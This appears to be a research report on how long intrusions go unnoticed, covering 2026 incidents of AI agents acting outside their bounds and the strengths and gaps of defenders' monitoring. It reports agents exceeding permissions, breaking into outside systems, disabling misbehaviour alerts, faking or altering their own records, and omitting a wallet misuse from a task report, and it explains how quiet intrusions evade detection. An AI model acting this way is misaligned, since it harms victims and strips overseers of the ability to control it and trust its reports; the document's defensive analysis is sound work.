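Mandiant publishes the best-known figures on dwell time, based on the intrusions it investigates each year. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) puts the median at 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in 2024. Over the longer term the median has fallen, from 146 days in 2015 to 10 in 2023, according to a news article reposted by Fixed Intel.

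Better detection explains part of that fall, but a change in the kind of crime may also have contributed. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand money, so they have to announce themselves. In 2025, victims learned of the intrusion from the attackers in 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases and 14% of all its cases. Those intrusions ended because the criminals had finished, but they count towards the median in the same way as intrusions that defenders spotted.

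Intruders who want to stay hidden go undetected for much longer. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities. Cases involving Brickstorm, a backdoor that gives an intruder continued access, averaged 393 days. Attackers install it on equipment such as virtual private network servers, which usually can't run endpoint detection.

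Investigators may not be able to reconstruct such a case even after they find it. Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). With a dwell time of 393 days, the logs from the first 303 days are gone, including any record of how the intruder got in. Network equipment also has little storage, so there may be hardly any other evidence.

### Intrusions that nobody counts

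Dwell time runs from the start of an intrusion until somebody finds it, so the statistics leave out undetected intrusions, which are probably among the longest.

Suppose that 100 intrusions begin on the same day. Defenders find 40 of them after 10 days and another 20 after 100 days, and the other 40 stay hidden. The published figures would cover only the 60 detected intrusions, with a median of 10 days. Including the hidden ones would raise the median to 100 days, because the 50th and 51st shortest intrusions are both in the 100-day group. The published median would be correct for the detected intrusions but only a tenth of the median for all 100.

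Now suppose defenders improve and find 25 of the hidden intrusions after 400 days. The figures then cover 85 cases, and the published median rises from 10 days to 100 even though security has improved. A similar effect could explain part of the rise from 11 to 14 days. Mandiant attributes that rise largely to espionage and North Korean workers, but its figures can't show whether those intrusions became more common or companies got better at finding them.

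Conversely, a low median doesn't show that few intrusions last long, because defenders may be finding only the ones that are easy to detect. Estimating how many stay hidden requires another source, such as a search of old records like the one by Bilge and Dumitras.

When a threat is new, the cases that will stay hidden longest also haven't had time to come to light. Claude Opus 4.6, the model that did best in Palisade's replication test, came out in February 2026. If criminals had started using it for quiet intrusions that month, and those intrusions had stayed hidden as long as the zero-day attacks did, about half would still have been unknown eight months later. A case that took as long to find as Stuxnet 0.5 would come to light after 2030. Nobody knows whether AI-run intrusions would follow the same pattern, but we would expect few early discoveries either way.

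### How far the precedents apply to AI

The malware that stayed hidden longest is a poor match for an AI that spreads freely, because skilled people used it against a few chosen targets. Fast16 spread only within network address ranges set by its operators, and it normally did not install where it detected certain security products. Stuxnet 0.5 could spread only when somebody opened an infected project file. After Stuxnet's developers gave it more ways to spread, it reached machines far outside its targets, and a malfunction on one computer led to its discovery.

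The AI agents that researchers have tested are also clumsier than ordinary malware, and an agent that carries its own model is far bigger. The component that spread the fast16 malware is about 315 kilobytes, while even a compressed model with 9 billion weights is about 14,000 times as large. An agent that used a model hosted elsewhere would be closer in size to the older malware.

Still, widespread malware isn't always found quickly. Conficker apparently went undetected for more than two months on hundreds of thousands of machines, and the most successful version of Stuxnet went undetected for almost three. Both ran on ordinary Windows computers, many of which had antivirus software. The Brickstorm cases suggest that malware can last longer on equipment that nobody monitors, and a cheap television box gets even less attention than a company's network equipment. The trade-off between growth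 and concealment therefore depends partly on which machines an AI would use.

Finding such a case afterwards could be harder than it was for older malware. SentinelOne and Symantec could identify fast16 and Stuxnet 0.5 years later because somebody had uploaded a copy of each to a scanning service. If the owners of infected devices wipe them or throw them away, no copy will be left to find. The Toronto worm also rewrote its own code, so a search for known file fingerprints, like Bilge and Dumitras's, could miss many of its copies. The model's weights might be easier to recognise, but finding them wouldn't prove an infection on a machine that had a legitimate copy of the same open-weight model.

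## How long did the AI agent incidents of 2026 go unnoticed?

The best-documented AI agent incidents of 2026 took between about a week and four months to become public. In several of them, the organisations whose systems the agents had entered noticed nothing, and the AI's developer later found the intrusion in its own records. Nobody has shown that any of these agents copied itself to another machine. The incidents are therefore evidence of how long AI activity can go unrecognised, but only indirect evidence of how long a self-spreading AI could.

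### The German wikis

In spring 2026 OpenAI was running agents that had to answer hard research questions. They probably had permission to read the web but not to post on it. The agents found they could write to some old wikis, websites that any visitor can edit, and used them to pass each other answers. Their tasks seem to have had a time limit, so a ready-made answer was useful.

Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026) summarises the timeline that outside researchers later put together. On 11 May agents posted test links on a wiki's practice page. On 24 May they began leaving lists of links on DseWiki, a little-used German-language wiki for programmers. Before the agents arrived, DseWiki had received about 20 edits in a decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

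A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June, nine days after they began, and started deleting them as spam. The agents kept posting and made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. On 19 June they worked out that someone was deleting pages and began making backup copies. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst on a different topic on 1 and 2 July.

The traces were in plain view. About half of the users had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", and they called themselves and each other agents. But the early posts were mostly lists of links, which look like ordinary spam. Reuters couldn't reach DseWiki's operator, so we don't know whether anyone there suspected an AI once the posts became conversations.

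Reports give different numbers of posts, mainly because they count different things. Reuters gives more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki alone, and SiliconANGLE gives roughly 17,000 posts there. noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to* gives about 18,000 messages, under more than 3,700 names, across a handful of wikis. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) places all 18,000 on DseWiki, which is probably a simplification. A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) rounds up to nearly 20,000 messages on public websites. An edit is also not quite the same as a message, and the researchers had to rebuild deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

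Those researchers were Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety nonprofit called Nightingale, and her colleagues Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. After the Hugging Face breach in July, they began looking for AI agents on the open internet. Among other methods, they asked an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website such agents might be able to write to. Its list included early wikis.

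The group found the posts in late August, about three months after they were made public and about two months after the agents had gone. It published its report on 4 September, 116 days after the first test links. The moderator had first noticed something 94 days before publication, so most of the delay came after a person had seen the evidence.

### When OpenAI learned of the wiki activity

OpenAI has confirmed that the agents were its own but has not said when it found out. According to tbreak's summary of the researchers' report, activity on the wikis dropped after visits from OpenAI's internet addresses on 21 June. The researchers think employees discovered the agents and shut them down. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* that OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face breach. If so, it knew for about 75 days before outsiders published the story.

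In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter give a later and vaguer date. Their sources said on or before 4 September that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago" and had kept it quiet while they dealt with the fallout from Hugging Face. Four people also said that some OpenAI investigators wanted to investigate more widely but met resistance from others in the company, including legal advisers.

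Both accounts could be right, because an engineer could have stopped the agents in June without senior officials hearing of it until later. A visit from a company address also doesn't show what the visitor understood, and a training run can end for unrelated reasons. Still, DseWiki had almost no readers, so a visit from OpenAI one day before the posts stopped is a strong hint that somebody there knew in June.

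OpenAI told Reuters before publication that it couldn't respond to a report it hadn't seen. It denied claims that its legal team had discouraged an investigation, and it said the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so didn't belong in a report on that breach. On 5 September it acknowledged the incident in a statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full. OpenAI said it had considered this a case of misalignment (an AI not doing what its developers intend) similar to ones it had already described, and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such cases.

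That explains why OpenAI might not have thought the incident worth announcing, but not when the company knew. Reuters asked about that and about the delay, and got no immediate answer (*OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour*, 2026). The European Commission may have a better record. It confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when the report had arrived, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026).

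Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Satter and Seetharaman on 9 September that OpenAI had not been in touch. He said DseWiki's operator had spent hours cleaning up.

### More sites within hours

Other people quickly found more sites after the report came out. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes how Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd usernames and phrases. Within a few hours, he was sharing sites that the report hadn't mentioned. He belongs to a volunteer group called Swarmchasers, which soon claimed to have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

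Other counts varied. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found traces on at least 10 sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 that nobody had disclosed before, and Von Arx's group counted 23. Its 9 September update reportedly listed 30 sites in total, presumably including those in its original report. The investigators used different methods, and their finds overlapped. Reuters could not check every claim, but everyone it interviewed agreed that there were more than ten. According to Axios, most finds were only a handful of posts, and volunteers hadn't yet traced most of the new sites to any company.

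Some of the traces had been public for months. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents made close to 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July. They also left more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites about a single task on cancer statistics in Iowa. A public statistics page at Vanderbilt University recorded agents requesting one campus news address tens of thousands of times, but apparently nobody asked what was causing the requests.

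Some of this activity came before the period the original report covered, so the true start may be earlier than 11 May and the delay longer than 116 days. Von Arx told Reuters, "We have no idea how much is out there." OpenAI said its wider review had so far found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face breach, which does not rule out many smaller cases.

On 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). These were its first reports under a new disclosure framework, which it had promised after the wiki story (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*).

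### The Hugging Face breach

The delay in the Hugging Face case depends on which event counts as the start. OpenAI executives said at a security conference in August that the behaviour began in May. During training, researchers had given models tasks that should have been impossible in the test environment, and agents began leaving notes for each other in an internal file store. Willison dates the start of this note-sharing to around 8 May.

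Representative Casar's office gives a timeline in a letter to OpenAI that draws on the August reports. Agents first crossed the boundary between OpenAI's systems and the internet on 26 May. OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and the evaluations continued both times. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that it missed or failed to act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). One sign came weeks before the Hugging Face attack, when agents found and exploited a flaw in the infrastructure that supported OpenAI's own security tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026).

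On 8 July, agents started using the message board on which they planned the attack. Reports usually date the attack to 11 to 13 July, about two and a half days. But Fortune (2026) reports that the agents entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July, and eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* cites Hugging Face as saying the activity lasted five days. These two accounts agree, since 9 to 13 July is five days counting both ends. The shorter period may cover only the main attack.

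Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, five to seven days after it began. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on 19 July and concluded on about 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July, by its own account the day after it understood what had happened.

How OpenAI found out is less clear. California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. That is compatible with the 19 July date if Hugging Face's warning came first, or if OpenAI saw the activity without realising that it had reached another company.

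OpenAI recognised its own agents 9 to 11 days after the break-in, 23 days after the alert of 27 June, and 55 days after the agents first crossed onto the internet. The two longer figures are more useful for judging its monitoring, because the agents were already out of bounds before the break-in and OpenAI's own systems had raised the alarm. A delay between an alert and recognition would be familiar to conventional security teams, since alerts are common and most turn out to be harmless.

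The agents in the July attack recruited each other, but nobody has reported that they installed copies of their model at Hugging Face. OpenAI had started the agents for its own tests and meant to keep them apart. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, investigated the attack with Redwood Research and found that roughly 1,200 agents had found a shared place to communicate and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Fortune's account of the May events says that the model "spun out multiple iterations of itself", which could sound like self-replication, but that is not what METR found in the July attack.

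### The METR and Redwood investigation

METR and Redwood published their findings on 26 August. Two METR researchers and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, had worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total. They took no payment from OpenAI. METR writes that an earlier draft noted gaps in the data, and that the fuller set of transcripts OpenAI supplied on 15 and 16 August made the report considerably stronger.

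The investigation focused on 7 to 13 July. Redwood Research says the team left out the earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how OpenAI investigated the problem and planned to fix it. The investigation also didn't cover the wiki activity. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did in that week, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI took so long to notice. No outsider has examined that question with comparable access.

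Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, told Nolan that the terms of the review made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal said that groups like METR depend on AI companies for access and have to consider how hard they can push them. Senator Blumenthal's office asked OpenAI whether it had refused the investigators any information.

According to Casar's letter, investigators found agents faking records of their own actions and trying to alter their transcripts, which could make it harder to reconstruct an incident from an agent's records. None of the agents alerted a human.

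### Intrusions that the victims missed

Hugging Face noticed its intruder, but the three organisations that Anthropic's Claude models broke into did not. *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* notes that Claude got in with basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic disclosed all three break-ins on 30 July, between 91 and 120 days after the first, which was in April. Khaleej Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed at least four such intrusions by mid-October.

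OpenAI's agents also entered four Australian government websites. On 18 June they reportedly reached one that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The government reportedly learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later. The agents wrote files inside that system. OpenAI apologised and said it had found no evidence that they had touched anyone's medical or criminal records. A test involving Google's Gemini in May also reportedly went unconfirmed until September, but the available dates are too rough to calculate the exact delay.

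A smaller incident took 91 days to find. On 26 June an OpenAI research model was working on a cryptocurrency application on a test network, where the tokens have no monetary value. It needed some tokens, so it found and used a stranger's wallet whose recovery phrase was public. The Vietnamese article *AI OpenAI tự biện minh rồi lấy tiền từ ví crypto lạ* reports that the model left this out of its final account of the task. OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September, when it extended its monitoring to old logs. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days and would have lost the record the day before.

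The clearest report of victims failing to notice an incident came from India. On 15 October, its national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, said AI companies had told it about agents that reached the live systems of several Indian organisations during research and testing. The agents read business records, including personal data. Aryan writes in *AI agents accessed Indian systems, sensitive data without consent* that none of the organisations had detected the access.

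An unnamed senior official told The Indian Express that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic (*IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents*). In one case, an agent working with information from an American company ended up in the systems of a Noida IT firm that had done work for that company. The official said the damage was limited because the developers found the activity in time. It's hard to judge whether they did, because CERT-In didn't say when the intrusions took place.

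The agents in India mostly used passwords and keys that somebody had left exposed, so their logins would have looked authorised.

CERT-In also found some AI-run attacks itself by searching for them. In those cases, criminals had deliberately used ready-made AI hacking tools against Indian companies for money. Outsiders can therefore recognise such attacks without help from an AI company, at least when the attackers want money and the damage occurs within hours.

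### Cases from later in the autumn

In another October case, the target noticed the agents. On 20 October, agents run by a research company, Trajectory Labs, probed the website of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* reports that Epoch detected the suspicious activity and set up a channel through which the agents could write to its staff, so it evidently thought they were AI. The story became public on 16 November, 27 days after the incident. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch couldn't confirm this independently. A company that doesn't study AI might have blocked the traffic without looking into it further.

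OpenAI has also disclosed incidents that affected no outside party. On 20 October it reported that agents had weakened or switched off alerts in an internal system that flags misbehaviour (Ghaffary 2026, *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*). On 18 November it described an agent that had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient (Hindustan Times). This disclosure came a few weeks after the incident, a much shorter delay than in the spring and summer cases.

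These published cases are probably a minority. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI refused to give the attorney general's office details of all the incidents it knew of, but admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has tested these allegations. Some of the 80 may have been minor or purely internal, so the figure isn't a count of break-ins. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* quotes OpenAI's reply that it had published a detailed report, commissioned an independent one and notified affected organisations. OpenAI also said the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has found.

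### The delays compared

The table puts the cases side by side. "Unclear" means that no reliable date is available.

| Case | Start | First noticed | Recognised as AI | Disclosed | Start to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German wikis | 11 May | 2 June, by a moderator, as spam | Late August, by outsiders; perhaps 21 June at OpenAI (disputed) | 4 September | 116 days |
| Hugging Face | 9 or 11 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face | By about 20 July | 16 July (breach), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 5–7 days (breach), 10–12 days (OpenAI's role) |
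| Three organisations entered by Claude | April | July, by Anthropic | July, by Anthropic | 30 July | 91–120 days |
| Gemini test | May | Unclear | Unclear | September | 3–5 months |
| Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | Unclear | Unclear | 10 September (to the government) | 84 days |
| Test-network wallet | 26 June | 25 September, by OpenAI | 25 September, by OpenAI | After 25 September | More than 91 days |
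| Indian organisations | Unclear | Unclear, by the developers | Unclear, by the developers | 15 October | Unclear |
| Epoch AI's website | 20 October | October, by Epoch AI | By 16 November | 16 November | 27 days |

The agents were conspicuous in all three cases where outsiders noticed them. In one they made thousands of edits on a nearly dead wiki, in another they took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, and in the third they probed the website of an organisation that knows AI well. The organisations that Claude entered and the ones in India missed quieter intrusions, in which the agents used weak or exposed passwords. These are too few cases to establish a rule, but ordinary intrusions follow the same pattern.

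The later discoveries also depended on earlier ones. Hugging Face's disclosure came first. Anthropic then searched its old test runs and found three break-ins, and the Nightingale researchers went looking for agents and found the wikis. Volunteers used usernames and phrases from the Nightingale report to find further sites. If the July attack had been quieter, much of this might still be unknown, even though the records already existed.

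Most of those records were transcripts that belonged to OpenAI or Anthropic. An agent running an open-weight model on hijacked machines would leave no transcripts with a developer, so investigators would have only what victims and outsiders could see. In these incidents, victims and outsiders often saw nothing, or something that looked like spam.

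## Which signals do defenders monitor, and how well do they work?

Defenders monitor known malicious files and addresses, the behaviour of programs, network traffic, logins, computing use, and traffic to unused internet addresses. In a June 2026 test against an AI attacker, the defenders noticed it within about two hours in 13 of 20 runs, mostly because it scanned the network and guessed passwords. These signals are much weaker against an attacker that logs in with a valid password. Even when they trigger an alarm, defenders can miss it among false ones.

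### Known files and addresses

Security software calculates a fingerprint for each file, a short code derived from the file's contents, and looks it up in a list of fingerprints from known malware. Firewalls can also check network addresses against a list of those attackers have used before. A match in either case raises an alarm. A fingerprint match is rarely wrong, because two different files almost never produce the same code.

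Defenders can add a fingerprint to the list only after someone has found and analysed the malware. The method therefore works well against a worm that sends every victim the same file, once an early victim has supplied a sample. It misses new malware and altered copies of old malware. Security companies also write looser signatures, which match a characteristic piece of code and so catch more variants. Even so, according to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026), signature matching and fixed alarm thresholds lead to blind spots, many false alarms and slow responses to new attacks.

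This method is even less effective against an AI that works out a new attack for each target, as the worm built by Guan and colleagues does. The code it uses to break into a web server may have little in common with the code it uses on a Windows computer, so a fingerprint of the first may not help defenders detect the second.

The Toronto worm used publicly known flaws, and HotHardware's *New AI Cyber Worm Thinks Up Its Own Attacks To Infect Computers* argues that existing tools for detecting attacks on those flaws should still work. That is plausible where a detection signature describes the flaw rather than one attacker's code. But the worm's test network had no such tools, so nobody has checked.

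### Endpoint detection

Endpoint detection records which programs start, which files they open, which accounts they use and which machines they contact. It raises an alarm when these actions resemble an attack. For example, a web server program might open a command line, search the disk for passwords and then connect to a machine it has never contacted. The alarm doesn't depend on the program's fingerprint, so it can work on code that nobody has seen before.

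Varying the method helps an attacker less here. An AI can write different commands for every target, but to spread, it still has to find another machine, get into it, copy something there and start it.

But administrators do many of the same things. Axelsson (1999) warned in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that making a pattern more general to catch more variations also increases the risk of false alarms.

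Endpoint products also have large gaps. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a 2024 study of three vendors' detection rules, which covered only about 48% to 55% of the techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Covering a technique didn't guarantee catching every real attack that used it. The paper also cites a test in which researchers ran four simulated attacks against eleven commercial products. Most of the products neither blocked nor logged most of the attacks.

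The biggest gap is probably equipment without endpoint detection, such as most household devices and the network equipment in the Brickstorm cases. If an AI spread only among such machines, defenders would have to detect it from its network traffic.

### Network traffic

Many organisations record which machine contacted which, when, and how much data they exchanged. Some also inspect the content, although encryption hides much of it. Typical alarms go off when a machine contacts a suspicious address or many other machines in a short time, or when a large amount of data leaves the network.

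Traffic records work well for detecting fast scanners and can reveal the transfer of a large model. Defenders who rely on them tend to miss small amounts of traffic to services the organisation already uses. Many organisations mainly monitor their internet connection, so they may have no record of one office computer attacking another.

Traffic monitoring has caught AI agents taking unauthorised actions. On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems during a routine test. The institute had run one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations on the internet. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

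Unlike most victims, the institute knew that AI agents were running on those systems and could compare the transfers with what the test was supposed to involve. An organisation at the other end might have seen only a few requests from an unfamiliar address.

The Toronto worm made no attempt to hide and would probably have set off network alarms too. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) considers the experiment stronger evidence that an AI worm can adapt than that it can operate covertly.

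AI copies could also spread faster than defenders respond. According to Air and colleagues, each replication in the Palisade experiments took 30 to 60 minutes, while intruders in the Mandiant figures they used went undetected for a median of 10 days. That is enough time for 240 to 480 generations if nothing goes wrong. A growing population of copies would leave far more traces than a typical intruder, so this comparison is too pessimistic. But a team that takes a day to investigate an alarm could still be dozens of generations behind.

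### Login records

Login systems record the account, time and source address of each attempt, and whether it succeeded. A long run of failures raises an alarm. A login from a new country, or two logins from distant places within minutes, may also raise one.

These alarms catch password guessing well. They are much less useful when an intruder has the right password, as in most of the Indian cases, because the record then shows an ordinary successful login.

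A defender can also look for logins that are valid but unusual, such as an accountant's account opening a software developer's server at 3 a.m. Axelsson calls this anomaly detection, as opposed to policy detection, where the defender decides in advance which behaviour to treat as an attack. Anomaly detection can catch an attack that nobody has described before, but it requires a good idea of what is normal, which is hard to get because people travel, change jobs and work late. Companies' own AI agents may make it harder, because they can log in at any hour and use many systems in quick succession.

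### Processor load and cloud bills

Operators record processor and memory use, mainly to keep services running. An alarm usually goes off when use stays above a set level for some time. This can reveal a model running on a server that should be idle, but it is less useful on a server that already runs AI models all day.

Cloud bills are a slower signal. Customers usually pay for a rented machine by the hour or second, whether it is busy or idle, so an intruder that takes over a running machine adds little to the bill. Data leaving the cloud costs extra, but at an assumed 9 cents per gigabyte, sending the 119-gigabyte model from Palisade's experiments would add about $11, which few companies would notice.

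An intruder that rents new machines or calls a commercial model on the victim's account can run up much larger charges, as in the cases Mandiant handled. Cloud customers can set an alert for unusual spending, which may warn them long before the monthly bill arrives. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how often processor load or a bill reveals an AI intruder.

### Network telescopes

The signals described so far depend on somebody monitoring the affected machine or its network. A network telescope, which is a block of internet addresses with no computers behind them, can detect infected machines anywhere. Nobody has a good reason to contact these addresses, so the traffic the telescope's operators record comes from scanners, misconfigured machines and the side effects of attacks on others.

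If a telescope covers a fraction *p* of all addresses and a worm picks addresses at random, each probe misses the telescope with probability 1 − *p*. If the choices are independent, all *n* probes miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so at least one reaches it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

CAIDA, a research group at the University of California San Diego, runs a telescope that once covered one in every 256 addresses of the older and still widely used internet protocol, IPv4. The telescope has since shrunk to about 0.254% of those addresses, or roughly one in 394, according to Degen, Kempen and colleagues, in *Through a Smaller Lens*. The formula gives these chances:

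| Random probes sent | Chance that at least one arrives, at 1 in 256 | At today's 0.254% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 32% | 22% |
| 256 | 63% | 48% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 92% |
| 10,000 | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

*Network Telescopes* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2004) gives the formula and applies it to a machine infected with a worm like Code Red, which spread in 2001. Such a machine sends about 10 probes per second. One of its probes would first reach the larger telescope after 25.6 seconds on average, and within 1.3 minutes 95% of the time. The average would be about 39 seconds for today's telescope and 19.4 days for one with only 256 addresses.

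A telescope can receive a worm's probe without anyone noticing the worm. In the one-hour samples that Degen and colleagues took in April 2025, the San Diego telescope received between 3.3 and 4.4 billion packets (small units of network data) per hour. A single probe wouldn't stand out in that volume, so analysts need several from the same source. Moore and colleagues calculate that if a machine sends 30,000 packets to random addresses, there is a 95.2% chance that at least 100 reach the larger telescope. At 10 packets per second, sending that many would take only 50 minutes.

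This assumes that the worm picks addresses at random. A program that contacts only known servers has no reason to contact an address with no server behind it, so *p* is effectively zero, and so is the chance that a telescope detects the program, however many targets it attacks. A worm that explores only the office network it is on, as the Toronto worm did in its tests, also sends nothing to a telescope.

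Real scanners fall between these extremes. Degen and colleagues found that 37% of the sources they observed contacted a block of addresses in each of three telescopes within an hour, so indiscriminate scanning is still common. The other 63% weren't necessarily selective, because a slow scanner might not reach all three in that time. An earlier study they cite found that 30% of scans in November 2014 concentrated on particular parts of the internet. Telescopes also work poorly for IPv6, the newer internet protocol, because it has far too many addresses to scan them all.

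If network telescopes show no sign of a new worm, that is good evidence that no AI is scanning the whole internet at random, but very weak evidence that none is spreading slowly to targets it picks.

### Why false alarms bury real ones

Suppose an organisation records a million events a day, of which ten are malicious. Its detector catches 90% of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it will flag nine malicious events and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 0.9% of its alarms are real.

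The detector looks accurate, but harmless events outnumber harmful ones by so much that even a tiny error rate produces many false alarms. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all takes about 84 hours, a full day's work for more than ten people.

Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching the last malicious event:

| Harmless events wrongly flagged | False alarms per day | Real alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
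|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

Axelsson made this argument with slightly different numbers. He assumed that a small network produces a million records a day, including 20 from two intrusions. If a detector flagged all 20 but also wrongly flagged one in 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and he expected that nobody would bother to respond to them. He doubted that detectors could keep false alarms to one in 100,000 harmless records while still catching most intrusions.

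His frequencies were assumptions, but later figures from real security teams look even worse. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study in which analysts faced 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them, or about 2 to 13 a day, came from true attacks. According to another source they cite, analysts spend more than a quarter of their time on false alarms.

False alarms also make companies cautious about automatic blocking. Microsoft advises customers to run new endpoint rules in observation mode for 30 days before letting them block anything, because wrongly stopping business software can do real damage.

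Defenders can do much better by combining events. Suppose an alarm requires a scan, an unusual login and a new program on the same machine, and the detector has the same error rates for each. If the errors are independent, it will catch all three steps of an attack 73% of the time, while only one in a billion harmless sets of three will trigger it. Real errors aren't independent, because an administrator installing software on several machines may do all three. Combining events can still help a lot, but many products don't take full advantage of it. According to an analysis of 16,400 results from 37 vendors, which Prinos and Brush also cite, alerts on single steps are too uncertain for products to act on.

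AI can help make those connections. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes an agent that re-examines security incidents for malicious activity that existing alerts missed. Over 120 days, it raised new alerts in about 15% of the incidents it investigated, and customer feedback indicated that 80.1% of its alerts were correct. If that rate held for all its alerts, about 12% of the investigated incidents contained malicious activity that the original alerts had missed.

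The high accuracy is less surprising because the agent started with incidents that other tools had already flagged, where malicious activity is far more common than among all events. For the same reason, the result can't show how many intrusions raised no alert.

### Tests against AI attackers

The most direct measurement comes from *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), which recorded the time from an attacker's first action to the defender's first alert or response. In each of 20 runs, Claude Opus 4.6 attacked a simulated network after being told to imitate one of five well-known hacking groups. Another AI agent defended the network, using open-source tools that collected logs and monitored the computers. The defender started 30 minutes earlier and could change passwords and settings in that time.

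The defender noticed the attacker in 13 runs, taking between 8 minutes and about two hours, with a median of 30 minutes. In four runs it never noticed, although the number in the paper's text is three. The other three runs produced no usable detection time, for example because the attacker crashed the test system's console. Network scans and repeated failed logins usually triggered detection.

Detecting the attacker didn't reliably stop it. Ten runs used a company network of about 20 machines, and the attacker won all ten. Even in the run with the fastest detection, it took over all 12 machines it could have taken. In another run, it gained complete control in 84 minutes and the defender never noticed. The other ten runs used a network split into separate zones, where the attacker took over almost nothing, even in a run where the defender missed more than 80,000 password guesses.

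In eight of the ten company runs, the attacker logged in to the defenders' own endpoint management tool with a preset password that nobody had changed, then sent its commands through that tool. Balassone and colleagues report that network monitoring couldn't detect this because the commands travelled over a trusted channel. Changing the preset passwords beforehand limited the damage more than detecting the attack quickly did.

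*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an earlier paper from the same line of research, reports a similar result. One AI defender noticed the attacker after about 20 minutes, roughly ten times faster than another, but the attacker still took control of 11 machines, the same number as with no defender. The slower defender did better because it had changed passwords in advance, which tripled the time the attacker needed.

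These results have limits. The attacker did not try to encrypt its control traffic or remove its traces, so a stealthier one might go unnoticed for longer. The defenders were AI agents that knew they were in an exercise, and the test networks had far less ordinary traffic than a working company. The researchers also built both the attack system and one of the defending models.

Commercial products can respond more forcefully. Prinos and Brush tested Microsoft Defender in a laboratory of eight machines against an automated attack tool made by their employer, Horizon3.ai. In early trials, alerts left over from previous runs made Defender treat the machines as high-risk. It then locked accounts, isolated machines and stopped the tool from stealing passwords or moving between computers. Several consecutive runs produced almost no attack data, so the researchers had to clear the old alerts before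 each test. Automatic response can therefore stop an attack at machine speed, but Defender already considered these machines suspicious, and a first intrusion on a machine with no recent alerts would be a harder test.

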